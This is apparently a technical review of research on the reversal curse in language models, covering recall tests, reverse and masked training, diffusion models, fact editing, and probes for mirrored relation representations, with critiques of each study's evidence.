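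Both designs depend on information that a general language model would not have. The researchers specified where in the network each person's representation was, and the memory layer relies on every name belonging to exactly one person. The experiments show that fixing the representations is enough to make reversal possible in small models, but not that large pretrained models fail for the same reason. Wang and Sun also didn't examine whether the successful models use a shared mechanism or a mirrored one.

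### The gap in leading models

On all these accounts, a model that learned a fact in one direction has no usable link in the other direction. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that large models usually store the link but have trouble recalling it. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question asked for the item that came second in the Wikipedia text, and a reverse question asked for the item that came first. For example, a direct question might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and the reverse question which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

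A model counted as having stored a fact if it could supply the second item when given the text leading up to it, either by continuing the text or by answering a question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the leading models at the time, passed this test for 95% to 98% of the facts. When GPT-5 had to reply without reasoning first, it correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions about the facts it had stored. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones.

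The 9-point gap is far smaller than the one Berglund and colleagues found in GPT-4, but the tests are very different. The parents of celebrities are often obscure, while the Wikipedia questions had to contain enough detail to identify a single answer. Other documents may also state the same facts in the opposite order, so a model could answer both questions by storing each direction separately. The 9-point gap therefore probably understates how hard it is for a model to reverse a fact it has seen in only one order.

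The test for stored facts could also have favoured direct questions, because the test and the direct questions ask for the same item. Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis on all the facts, whether or not the model had stored them, and still found that reverse questions were harder.

### Does recognising the answer show that the link is stored?

The main evidence for the recall view comes from multiple-choice questions. When Calderon and colleagues gave models four possible answers, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. They concluded that the models associate the two items in both directions, since otherwise the models should struggle with reverse questions in any format.

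But a table of one-way entries could produce the same result. Suppose a model has stored only "Oasis → the Boardwalk" and is asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, with Oasis among the options. The model can look up where each band first played and choose the band whose venue matches. It never has to retrieve the band from the club, because the question already includes the band's name.

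Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, provide good evidence that models do something like this. They fine-tuned six models on facts about invented celebrities, again with some giving the name first and others the description first, and tested them with open and multiple-choice questions. The results for Llama-3-8B were typical. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

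| Order in training | Open, forward | Open, reverse | Multiple choice, forward | Multiple choice, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 94.4% | 2.7% | 71.8% | 78.3% |
| Description, then name | 86.1% | 4.9% | 31.4% | 28.1% |

When facts had the description first, the models could name the person when asked directly but did little better than chance when choosing the correct name from four options. If the models stored links that work both ways, these facts should have produced the same pattern as the first row, which looks like evidence of such links when taken alone.

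Lin and colleagues suggest that models recall facts by starting from names. When they asked four of the fine-tuned models to write down a relevant fact before choosing an answer, the fact began with a name in 70% to 100% of cases. A name in the question leads the model to the right description only if the name came first in training. One model, asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", wrote that it was Xavier Pendleton, one of the wrong options, and then chose him. Training for 20 passes through the data instead of three did not help.

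Lin and colleagues nevertheless see the success in the first row as a sign that models understand that A and B are equivalent and are merely bad at recalling this backwards. But by their own explanation, a model could succeed without that understanding, just by looking up each name in the trained direction. Recognition shows that the model has stored some connection between the two items, but not that it can use the connection in both directions or that both directions share a mechanism.

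The probabilities that Berglund and colleagues measured are harder to reconcile with the recall view. Even a link from the description to the name that was too weak to produce the answer should have made the right name slightly more likely than a random one, and they found no such increase. Their facts were new and appeared in only one order, whereas the models that Calderon and colleagues tested had probably seen many of the Wikipedia facts in several forms. Perhaps the reverse link is missing for new facts seen in one order, but present and weak for many of the Wikipedia facts.

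### What step-by-step reasoning changes

Letting GPT-5 reason before answering raised its score by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse questions, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. Reasoning narrowed the gap in nine of the 13 models. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Gemma 3 models, which had no special training in reasoning and only received a prompt to think step by step.

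Calderon and colleagues argue that reasoning mainly helps a model find facts it has already stored. By reasoning, the models trained to do so recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. Their answers also became more consistent, so the improvement did not come only from trying a wider range of guesses.

A model could still find a stored fact without a link from B to A. If asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, it could recall that the club was in Manchester, list bands from the city, and recall where each first played until it reached Oasis. The last step uses the fact in its original direction, from Oasis to the Boardwalk. If models do this, reasoning should help most when the question suggests a short list of candidates, and much less when it gives only an obscure name such as Mary Lee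 Pfeiffer. Researchers could test this by grouping reverse questions by the number of plausible answers they suggest and comparing how much reasoning helps in each group.

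## Training methods that make reverse questions answerable

Several training methods enable a model to answer reverse questions that it would otherwise get wrong. Such a model might store a fact once and use it in both directions, or store it separately for each direction. If someone corrected the fact in one direction, only a model that stored it once would then give the corrected answer in both.

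### Supplying a signal in both directions

The probability that Ann and Ben appear together in a sentence can be broken down in two ways:

P(Ann, Ben) = P(Ann) × P(Ben | Ann) = P(Ben) × P(Ann | Ben).

Ordinary training on "Ann is the parent of Ben" teaches a model to predict "Ben" from "Ann" but not the reverse, because the model predicts each word from the words before it. In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trace the reversal curse to this restriction. In their experiments, using larger models or training on reversed tokens did not solve the problem, but training that did not favour one order of prediction helped considerably.

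In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once as written and once backwards. "Cruise was born to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to born was Cruise", so the model has to predict Cruise after seeing his mother's name. Names have to stay intact for this to work well. In a test with made-up names, reversing the order of all words, including those within names, gave 96% accuracy for two-word names but only 2% for five-word names.

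Another version cuts the text into random chunks and reverses their order. On the invented celebrities from the original reversal-curse experiment, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reverse queries from 0% to 99% when the name came first in the training text, and from 4% to 70% when the description came first.

The links that models learn this way can be narrow. In a test on invented biographies, a model trained with names kept intact could give the full name for 99% of people from their other details, but the last name for only 0.3% when asked for the last name alone. It apparently had to write the first name before it could retrieve the last name.

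Masked fine-tuning gives a left-to-right model a similar signal without reversing the text. In *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) put each text in the prompt with random words hidden and trained the model to write out the complete text. If the hidden word is "Ann", the model has to work it out from "Ben", even though Ann comes first in the sentence. For celebrities whose names came first in training, Llama-3.1-8B's score on reverse queries was 0 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.95 after masked fine-tuning. The score is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply, which is more lenient than requiring an exact match. Ordinary fine-tuning did almost no better when the training data included paraphrases that kept the original order.

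A diffusion language model learns from the start by filling in randomly hidden words, using the text on both sides. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* compares two such models, LLaDA and Dream, with three left-to-right models after fine-tuning them on parent-child facts stated in one direction. The diffusion models answered 44% to 54% of reverse queries correctly, compared with at most 16% for Llama-3.1-8B and at most 3% for the two Qwen models.

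Diffusion models still do better on forward queries, and the wording of the question also matters. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained LLaDA, a diffusion model, on sentences of the form "A's parent is B". The model then correctly answered 92% of questions like "Who is A's parent?" but only 47% of questions like "Who is B's child?". It correctly answered 24% of questions like "Whose child is A?", which has the same answer as the first question. The paper concludes that the model treats a relation and its converse as independent surface patterns.

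But the last stage of training used only one form of question. When the researchers changed that form to "A is whose child?", accuracy on "Whose child is A?" rose to 83% and accuracy on "Who is A's parent?" fell to 6%. Much of the gap therefore seems to depend on which form of question the last stage used, and accuracy alone can't show how the model stores the relation.

### Which name the model has to predict

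In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined what changes inside a model when it learns to answer reverse queries. They compared ordinary next-word training with masked fine-tuning and masked language modelling, in which a model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides.

They used four datasets:

- *Simple Reversal* has 1,000 symbols and 20 relations, each with a reverse relation. The training data gave both directions of nearly every fact but omitted the reverse of 200.
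- *Nonsense Entities* has 100 comparisons between invented words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The training text also stated 40% of them in reverse.
- *Fictional Celebrity* uses the invented celebrities and their descriptions.
- *Semantic Structure* arranges 110 invented categories in a hierarchy, with sentences such as "gruds are a type of abmes".

In each case, the models saw the test facts in only one direction and then had to answer the reverse query. Models trained the ordinary way scored close to zero. The table gives results for the two masked methods on three of the datasets. The last column covers versions that never hid the source, the item that came first in the original fact and is the answer to the reverse query.

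| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Either method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense Entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional Celebrity | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The first two columns do not compare the methods fairly. For the two datasets in ordinary language, the researchers used BERT-Large, an older model with 340 million parameters, for masked language modelling and a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 for masked fine-tuning. They trained both kinds of model from scratch only on Simple Reversal.

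The last column shows the clearest result. In masked fine-tuning, the model still had to write out the source, but it could copy the source from the prompt instead of inferring it from the other item. Without practice at that inference, it answered no reverse queries correctly.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also tried the opposite restriction with masked language modelling, hiding the source and the relation but never the second item. The model then scored 0% on the forward query, which asks for the second item. This suggests that using a name as a clue does not teach a model to produce it as an answer. However, a model that never has to output a name may have trouble producing it for any question, so this result is weaker evidence about how the model stores facts.

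The successful models connected two names only when the relation allowed it, so they had learned more than an association between the names. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp".

### Two tests for a common representation

Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the successful models' internal states during forward and reverse queries to find out whether the models store one fact or two. They recorded the activity inside the MLP layers at the point where each model produces its answer, and measured the cosine distance between states, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them.

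The states for the two directions of a fact were far apart under both methods, averaged over 20 facts. With masked language modelling, they were about as far apart as the states for unrelated facts.

Two distant states could still be systematically related, so the researchers also subtracted the state for the reverse query from the state for the forward query. They trained a probe to distinguish these differences from the differences between the states for two separate facts. If reversing a fact always moved the state in a similar direction, the probe should have succeeded.

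With masked fine-tuning, the probe could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts, and with masked language modelling, it mainly confused reversals with pairs of facts that had the same source. The researchers concluded that both methods teach the model a separate entry for each direction rather than a single fact it can use in both directions.

The distance test is weak evidence for that conclusion because the two queries have different answers. A state that is about to produce "Ben" has to differ from one that is about to produce "Ann", even if both answers come from the same record. Suppose that each state is the sum of a part for the fact and a part for the answer, that all the parts are at right angles, and that the answer part is three times as long. The two directions have only the fact part in common, so the cosine distance between them is

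1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.9.

Two unrelated facts would have a distance of 1. The states would look almost unrelated despite the part they share, and an average over 20 facts could easily fail to show the difference.

The mirrored toy model from the start is an even clearer counterexample. It uses the same matrix for both queries, but one query produces Ann's vector and the other produces Ben's, and these may be as far apart as the vectors for any two people.

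Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that their probe tests only for linear structure and could miss a nonlinear link. It could also miss some linear ones. For example, moving forward an hour on a clock face is a rotation, which is a linear transformation. But the step from 12 to 1 points mostly to the right, the step from 6 to 7 points mostly to the left, and the steps average to zero over the whole clock. The differences between random pairs of hours also average to zero. The probe was a logistic regression, which can't separate two equally large groups with the same average, so it would do no better than chance at telling the one-hour steps from the random differences.

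A better test would fit a transformation from forward to reverse states on some facts and try it on others. The two existing tests also give opposite impressions of which method groups facts more strongly by source, so relying on them for details of how the models organise facts would be unwise.

The results count against the simple possibility that both queries lead to nearly the same state. The case for two entries depends more on the training experiments, where training on either direction alone did not teach the model the other.

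### The same evidence in a different word order

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* seems to support the opposite conclusion for diffusion models, because in its theory forward and reverse queries draw on the same stored evidence.

The theory concerns a model with one attention layer. Suppose the model has to fill the blank in "(blank) is the parent of Ben". The word "Ben" adds

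α × Y(Ann, Ben)

to the score for "Ann", where α is the attention weight from the blank to "Ben", and Y(Ann, Ben) is how strongly the model has learned that "Ben" is evidence for "Ann". Training on this sentence increases Y(Ann, Ben). This is the storage step.

The model can then use the same value of Y to complete "Ben is the child of (blank)". Only α changes, because "Ben" is now to the left of the blank. This works when the model encodes relative positions, as most current models do, because position then affects the attention weights but not the information that attention passes on.

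In the routing step, the model has to find "Ben" from the new position. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the attention scores in the two word orders are positively correlated, so a blank that attends strongly to "Ben" on one side should tend to do so on the other.

For example, suppose training increases Y(Ann, Ben) from 0 to 4, while the scores for three other candidates stay at 0. If α is 0.8 in the original order, the score for "Ann" is 3.2 and its probability rises from 25% to 89%. If α is 0.5 in the new order, the score is 2 and the probability rises to 71%, although the model was never trained on that order.

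Experiments with one-layer models support this account. The researchers trained models on pairs of symbols in a fixed order and then tested the opposite order. On sequences of ten symbols, a left-to-right model scored 0% and a diffusion model scored 43%. The diffusion model's score fell to 12% when they replaced its position encoding with one that alters the stored information, and rose to almost 100% with one that only adjusts attention for distance. In LLaDA and Dream, the attention scores for the two orders were also positively correlated, and reverse answers became more likely during training. These results fit the account but do not show that it explains how such large models work.

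The theory is compatible with the finding of two entries because the two papers compare different pairs of queries. In the theory, the "forward" and "reverse" queries both give Ben and ask for Ann, and they differ only in word order. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared a query that gives Ann with one that gives Ben.

| Query | Given | Asked for | Entry in the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is the parent of (blank) | Ann | Ben | Y(Ben, Ann) |
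| (blank) is the parent of Ben | Ben | Ann | Y(Ann, Ben) |
| Ben is the child of (blank) | Ben | Ann | Y(Ann, Ben) |

In the theory, the last two queries use the same entry. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the first and last, which use different entries in the theory too. Masked training improves both entries because it sometimes hides Ben and sometimes hides Ann. If it never hides Ann, nothing increases Y(Ann, Ben), which would explain why accuracy on reverse queries fell to 0%.

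The theory predicts that hiding only the source should help a model answer the reverse query. On Simple Reversal, that was enough for masked fine-tuning, but masked language modelling worked reliably only when the second item was hidden too. This doesn't contradict the theory, which covers only one layer and predicts an improvement rather than a correct answer, but nobody has explained why the two methods differ.

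The one-layer model also ignores the relation when it uses "Ben" as evidence for "Ann". It would therefore tend to fill the blank in "Ben is the parent of (blank)" with "Ann", the kind of mistake that the models trained by Coda-Forno and colleagues did not make. Larger models must take the relation into account somehow, but the theory does not cover how.

A direct test would compare the model's internal states for the last two queries in the table. Both queries have the answer "Ann", which alone should make the states similar, so the experiment would also need queries that lead to "Ann" from other facts.

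### Correcting a fact in one direction

A more direct way to test whether a model stores a fact once or separately for each direction is to change one direction and see whether the other changes too. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) did this with LLaDA and Dream in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, editing the weights of an early MLP layer to give the models new facts. For example, if an edit makes Paris the capital of England, the reverse query is which country has Paris as its capital, and the model should now rank England above France.

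| Version of the model | LLaDA, reverse queries | Dream, reverse queries |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Forward edit only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Forward and reverse edits | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Both, fitted to varied wordings | 63.2% | 83.6% |

The forward edit worked about 95% of the time on the original wording but had essentially no effect on reverse queries. Fine-tuning on the new facts did not improve the reverse answers either. The researchers had to add a separate edit for the reverse direction to change those answers.

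The forward edit did improve accuracy on yes-or-no questions such as whether the capital of England is Paris, by 8 points for LLaDA and 14 for Dream. The model can check such an answer in the forward direction, as it can with the multiple-choice questions about Oasis.

Guo and colleagues also found that the two directions use the same early components. Attention in the first layer moves information about the relation to the position of the visible name, and the next few MLP layers use the name and relation together to look up the fact. When the researchers hid only the subject, this happened at the object's position instead. Counting shared components would therefore show a large overlap, even though each direction needs its own stored entry.

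This is better evidence for two entries than the distances between states, but facts that a model learns in ordinary training could have closer links than facts that researchers insert by editing. The editing method changes the model's response to one kind of internal state, and a reverse query produces a different one. Reverse queries triggered the forward edit at only 8% of full strength, compared with about 61% for paraphrases of the forward question.

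### The identity bridge

The methods described so far all train the model to predict the first item from the second. The identity bridge of Ma and colleagues instead adds sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These sentences are enough to make reverse questions answerable in the one-layer theory described earlier.

That version failed in a real language model. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 randomly matched couples, the model never learned to answer the reverse queries. They had more success with three kinds of training question:

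- "The name of Alice's husband is?", with the answer "Bob"
- "The wife of Alice's husband is?", with the answer "Alice"
- "The name of Bob is?", with the answer "Bob"

The test question was "The wife of Bob is?". In the training data, "Alice's husband" and "Bob" have the same name, and the wife of "Alice's husband" is Alice. To answer, the model has to transfer a property from one description to the other. Ma and colleagues compare this to learning that one person lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, then inferring that someone else who lives in Japan also speaks Japanese.

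The 50% accuracy mentioned earlier came from repeating the first question six times. Results for parents and children were similar. Accuracy fell sharply as names got longer, from close to 100% when each name was a one-token number to 10% for names of three tokens. The setting for weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small, also made a large difference. The main obstacle was that the model took a shortcut and copied the name from the question, answering that Bob's wife was Bob.

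Ma and colleagues see this as evidence that the reversal curse is not a fundamental limit of left-to-right models, and that suitable data can encourage these models to learn higher-level rules instead of memorising facts. The first point seems right, since the model answered many reverse queries without training on them. The evidence for a general rule is weaker because every couple in the test had its own bridge sentences in training. A stricter test would train the model on all three questions for some couples and only the first question for others, then ask for the wives in the second group.

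Even a model that passed that test could store the forward and reverse links separately. In the one-layer theory, the two links are in different blocks of the weight matrix. Training on the forward fact and the bridge sentences fills in both blocks, but changing the forward block afterwards would leave the reverse block unchanged.

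## Models in which one direction determines the other

If a model stored a relation and its converse together, learning or correcting a fact in one direction would also determine it in the other. Two studies trained models that come close to behaving this way. These models answered reverse questions that the training data did not answer, and in one study, correcting a fact also changed the answer to the converse question.

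### Families with missing parents

Kim and colleagues trained models with 206 million parameters from scratch on text about 1,000 invented families. Each family has ten members. Two older couples each have a son and a daughter, and one couple's son is married to the other's daughter. This younger couple also has a son and a daughter. Eight relations connect the members (husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister), which makes 36 facts per family. All members of a family share a middle name and a last name, and the text states each fact in a bare sentence, such as "Emily Scott Wall husband Curtis Scott Wall".

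For half of the families, the text gave all 36 facts. For the other half, it left out the 12 facts about who someone's father or mother was. It might say that Jacob's son is Dalton, for example, but never that Dalton's father is Jacob. The researchers then asked the models for the missing fathers and mothers.

To answer, the model has to do more than reverse a fact. Dalton is also the son of Jamie, so reversing the "son" relation gives two parents, and the model has to pick the father. It could do so by combining the reversed fact with the fact that Jamie's husband is Jacob. It might also rely on first names, because the researchers drew women's and men's names from separate lists.

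The 27 models differed only in their random seed and in the strength of weight decay, which keeps weights small. When weight decay was below 1, every model did badly on the missing facts. At higher settings, some models got nearly all of them right while others still failed. The failing model that Kim and colleagues examined most closely scored below 40%. Guessing among the family's three fathers, or its three mothers, would score 33%. The model could apparently identify the right family and sex but not the right parent, so the failure was probably in the reversal.

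The task was in some ways easier than reversing facts about invented celebrities. Each training document contained all the facts about one family. The researchers shuffled the sentences into 1,000 orders, so Jacob's name often came after Dalton's in the same document, even though no sentence named Dalton and then his father. The shared family name also reduced the possible answers from 10,000 people to ten. That may be why some of these models succeeded with three-part names, while the ordinary transformers that Wang and Sun trained reversed no facts once the names had two parts. The training settings also differed, and nobody has tested which difference matters.

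### Why weight decay can favour a rule

Weight decay favours whichever circuit gives the same answers with smaller weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) call such a circuit more efficient in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. A circuit that memorises needs larger weights as it stores more facts, but the weights a general rule needs stay the same size however many facts it covers. With enough data, the rule needs smaller weights than memorisation, so weight decay favours it.

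The families show how this could produce answers to questions that training never asked. The training text contains

500 × 36 + 500 × 24 = 30,000

facts, and 6,000 of them are father and mother facts that follow from the others. Suppose that a rule for deriving these 6,000 takes as much weight as storing 2,000 facts. A model with the rule then saves the equivalent of 4,000 stored facts. Once the rule exists, it also works for the other 500 families, although nothing in training rewarded the model for those answers.

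Varma and colleagues tested their account by taking networks that had learned a general rule and training them further on much less data. As they predicted, the networks went back to memorising. They also predicted that the amount of data needed for a network to favour the rule over memorising does not depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some. This seems to conflict with the failures at low weight decay in the family experiment. But stronger weight decay can make networks switch to the rule sooner, and Kim and colleagues stopped training every model after 20 passes through the data, so the models with weak decay may not have trained long enough to switch.

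The effect of weight decay depends on its amount and timing. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, trained small transformers to apply two permutations in a row and tested them on pairs they had not seen together. Accuracy stayed near chance without weight decay, and too much of it brought most settings back to chance. Applying weight decay only for a quarter of training, in the middle, gave up to 93% accuracy, about as much as applying it throughout. Applying it only in the first or last quarter gave chance accuracy (15%). Whether a model learns a rule or a table can therefore depend on details of training unrelated to the facts themselves.

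### A small example of the transpose

Kim and colleagues used the score sᵀMo from the mirrored toy model to find out what the successful models had learned. This score is called bilinear because doubling either the subject's vector s or the object's vector o doubles the score.

Suppose that Emma is married to Finn and Gina is married to Hal, and that a model gives them these vectors:

- Emma: (1, 0)
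- Gina: (0, 1)
- Finn: (1, 1)
- Hal: (2, 1)

Let the matrix M for "husband" have the rows (−1, 2) and (1, −1). To score "Emma's husband is Finn", first multiply M by Finn's vector:

(−1 × 1 + 2 × 1, 1 × 1 − 1 × 1) = (1, 0).

Multiplying this by Emma's vector, entry by entry, and adding the results gives a score of 1. The same steps with Hal's vector give (0, 1) and a score of 0, so the model picks Finn.

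Finn becomes the subject in the question "Who is Finn's wife?" The transpose Mᵀ, with rows (−1, 1) and (2, −1), gives Emma the higher score. Using M itself would give the wrong answer.

| Candidate fact | Matrix | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Emma's husband is Finn | M | 1 |
| Emma's husband is Hal | M | 0 |
| Finn's wife is Emma | Mᵀ | 1 |
| Finn's wife is Gina | Mᵀ | 0 |
| Finn's wife is Emma | M | 0 |
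| Finn's wife is Gina | M | 1 |

The transpose works because each entry of M weights the product of one entry of Emma's vector and one entry of Finn's. Transposing M keeps these pairings and only swaps which person is the subject, so both calculations add up the same products.

### What the probes found

Kim and colleagues recorded a vector for each person at the last token of their name and used these vectors to fit one matrix per relation. They fitted the matrices on 125 families and tested them on 125 others, all from the half with complete facts. In the successful model, accuracy peaked above 95% in layers 6 to 9 (chance was one in three). In the failing model, accuracy stayed low in every layer.

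Two simpler descriptions did much worse, and neither did much better than chance on average. One adds a fixed vector to the subject's vector to reach the object's, which worked only for husband and wife. The other uses a matrix to turn the subject's vector into the state from which the model produces its answer. These results suggest that the structure in the successful model lies in how the vectors for pairs of people relate to each other.

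The researchers then tested whether the transpose of one relation's matrix would work for the converse relation. They used the transposed husband matrix for "wife" and the transposed sister matrix for "brother", and vice versa. The transposes were highly accurate in the same middle layers of the successful model, but inaccurate in the failing one.

This result is weak evidence of a mirrored mechanism because the method of fitting the matrices almost guarantees it. The method uses one vector for each person, whether the person is the subject or the object, and finds the matrix whose scores best match a grid with a 1 for every true fact and a 0 for every false one. The grid for "wife" is the grid for "husband" with its rows and columns swapped, and the best matrix for a swapped grid is the transpose of the best matrix for the original. The two matrices are therefore transposes of each other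 whatever mechanism the model uses, apart from small differences in the settings used to fit them. The same applies to "brother" and "sister", since every pair of siblings in these families is a boy and a girl. The transpose test adds almost nothing to the finding that the ordinary probe works for both relations.

A test that could fail would use two vectors for each person, one from sentences where they are the subject and one from sentences where they are the object. The husband matrix would then connect women as subjects to men as objects, and the wife matrix men as subjects to women as objects. If Wang and Sun are right that models represent a person differently in the two roles, the transpose of the husband matrix would not work as the wife matrix, or vice versa.

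The transpose test also left out parents and children. None of the eight relations is the converse of "father", because a father's child may be a son or a daughter. The test covered only husband and wife, and brother and sister, and the training text gave those facts in both directions for every family. So the test provides no direct evidence about the missing facts that the successful model inferred.

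A separate test of composition is more informative. Dalton's father is the husband of Dalton's mother, so multiplying the matrices for "mother" and "husband" should give a matrix that works for "father". In the successful model it did, and three similar combinations also worked. Although this is still only evidence from a probe, the fitting method does not guarantee the result, because the product works only if the people's vectors are arranged suitably.

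### Changing a husband and finding a new wife

The editing experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the model and then checks its answers. Kim and colleagues changed one woman's husband to another man with the same family name by training the output weights of a single MLP layer until the model named the new man. They then asked the model who his wife was, who his children were, and who the children's father was, without training it on any of these answers. They made 50 such edits to each model and tried all 12 layers.

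Both kinds of model learned the new husband almost perfectly. The models that had inferred the missing parents also changed many of their related answers, whereas the others almost never did. Those that had inferred the parents kept more unrelated facts intact.

The small example shows how one change could have all these effects. Suppose the edit moves Emma's vector from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and leaves M unchanged. M now scores Hal as Emma's husband, and Mᵀ scores Emma as Hal's wife, so no separate entry for the wife needs correcting. If the models work this way, edits should work best in the layers that build the person's vector, before later layers use it. That fits the results, since edits spread best from layers 1 to 4, while the bilinear structure was clearest in layers 6 to 9.

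These results are strong evidence that the successful models don't use separate mechanisms for a relation and its inverse. They are quite different from the usual result in pretrained models, where editing a fact tends to leave its reverse unchanged.

Across the models, a straight line based on the bilinear probe's peak accuracy accounted for about 94% of the variation in how far edits spread (R² = 0.939). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the models either inferred nearly all the missing facts or failed, and two well-separated groups can produce a high R² even if the two quantities are unrelated within each group. The measure of spread also averages over the new wife, the children and the children's father, so it isn't specific to the converse.

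Nobody has yet shown that the bilinear structure causes the edits to spread. Kim and colleagues suggest that certain attention heads implement the relation matrices, since attention scores pairs of tokens with a bilinear function. A direct test would be to find the heads that the model uses to answer questions about husbands, ablate them, and check whether it can still answer questions about wives.

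### Left, right and back again

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, studied the same question in a more abstract setting. They built artificial worlds with 1,024 states and a few actions that led from one state to another. In one world the actions were "left" and "right", and each undid the other. The researchers chose at random where "left" led from each state, so a state's label gave no hint about its neighbours.

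They withheld 10% of the steps for one of the actions from the training data. For example, the data might show that a step left from state 2 leads to state 1, but not that a step right from state 1 leads to state 2. A model can work out the missing step only if it has learned that the two actions are inverses.

The models trained on two-step paths in one of two ways. When the middle state was visible, a model received the starting state and the first action, predicted the middle state, and then received the correct middle state before predicting where the second action led. When the middle state was hidden, the model made the same two predictions from only the starting state and the two actions. Everything else was the same, and the final test always used single steps.

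Detkov and Thomson repeated the experiment in worlds with other rules, using four kinds of network, including transformers. The table shows the average accuracy on the withheld steps.

| Rule of the world | Middle state visible | Middle state hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Each of two actions undoes the other | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Two actions lead to the same place in either order | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| One action equals two others in sequence | 0.1% | 88.8% |
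| An action repeated four times returns to the start | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Two actions are always identical | 100% | 100% |

Hiding the middle state raised the average for the first three rules from under 1% to 96%. With the middle state visible, larger networks, more states and longer training made no difference. Learning was slow even with it hidden. Transformers in the left–right world got all the training steps right after 1,200 rounds of training but needed about 16,000 to get half of the withheld steps right.

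### Why hiding the middle state helps

As a simple example, suppose a model represents each state with a single number, and the states have the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The action "right" doubles the value and "left" halves it. The actions undo each other because the product of their multipliers, 2 and 0.5, is 1.

Suppose another model multiplies by 6 for "right" and by 1.5 for "left", then divides by 3 just before answering. A step right from 4 gives 4 × 6 ÷ 3 = 8, and a step left gives 4 × 1.5 ÷ 3 = 2. Every one-step answer is correct, although the product of the multipliers is 9.

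If the middle state is visible, training cannot distinguish between these models, because each step starts from a correct value. If it is hidden, the second model has to carry on from its own internal result. For a step right and then a step left from 4, it gives

4 × 6 × 1.5 ÷ 3 = 12

instead of 4. Training would correct this error, and so push the product of the two multipliers towards 1.

Real networks use a vector for each state and something like a matrix for each action. When the middle state is visible, the result of a step left from t doesn't have to match the vector for s, the state it reaches. If the training data doesn't include the step right from s, nothing then trains the model to answer t. When the middle state is hidden, the second step has to start from the result of the first, so training pushes that result toward the vector for s. The many paths that go left and then right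 also require the "right" matrix to undo the "left" matrix. Together, these requirements make a step right from s lead back to t.

Detkov and Thomson checked this in simple networks whose action matrices can be read directly from their weights. They compared the product of the "left" and "right" matrices with the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The cosine similarity was 0.87 after training with the middle state hidden and 0.00 after training with it visible. The simple networks also succeeded and failed at the same rules as the larger ones. This is good evidence of a mirrored mechanism in these small networks, because each direction has its own matrix and inverting one gives approximately the other.

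The mechanism also depends on what else the training data contain about the two states. In one experiment, the researchers added a third action that led to unrelated states. Transformers still recovered 71% to 86% of the withheld rightward steps from s to t. When the researchers also withheld the leftward steps out of s and into t, so that only the unrelated action connected these states to the rest of the world, the transformers recovered none. This may help explain why models trained on isolated pairs of names fail to reverse them, since each name appears in only one fact.

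### Answering with the wrong action

When a model got a withheld step wrong, it often gave the result of a different action from the same state. In the left–right world, that means answering a question about a step right with the state to the left. These "copy" errors made up 64% of the mistakes when the middle state was visible and 36% when it was hidden, averaged over networks and all the rules except the one where the actions were identical. The training data contradicted the copied answers at almost every state.

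For a relation and its inverse, a copy error would mean naming someone's predecessor when the question asked for the successor. Counting only correct answers would not distinguish this from naming a random person, but a copy error shows that the model has found a neighbour and used the wrong direction. Tests in both directions should therefore record which wrong answers a model gives.

### Successors and parents in language models

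Detkov and Thomson then fine-tuned four small pretrained language models, with 270 million to 4 billion parameters, on facts about roughly 500 people for each relation. They took the facts from Wikidata, an open database, and changed the names. One version of the text named the person in the middle, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". The other left that person out, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Both versions also stated single facts, so the models could still learn who Dana's parent was.

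The researchers used "inverse" in the strict sense, which covers successor and predecessor but not parent and child. They also tested whether the models could combine two parent facts to name a grandparent.

| Withheld facts | Middle person hidden |
|---|---|
| Successor and predecessor | 45% |
| Parent and child | No transfer |
| Grandparent | 73% |

When the text named the middle person, the models got about 1% of the successor, predecessor and grandparent questions right and showed no transfer for parent and child either. These figures are averages over the four models, each trained only once. The researchers later used more natural articles and models of up to 14 billion parameters and got similar results for grandparents, but they did not repeat the successor or parent tests at that scale.

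Ordinary fine-tuning usually leaves accuracy on reverse questions near zero, so 45% is notable. But the researchers did not examine the internal states of these language models. The correct answers might come from a pair of internal transformations that undo each other, as in the small networks, or from something else.

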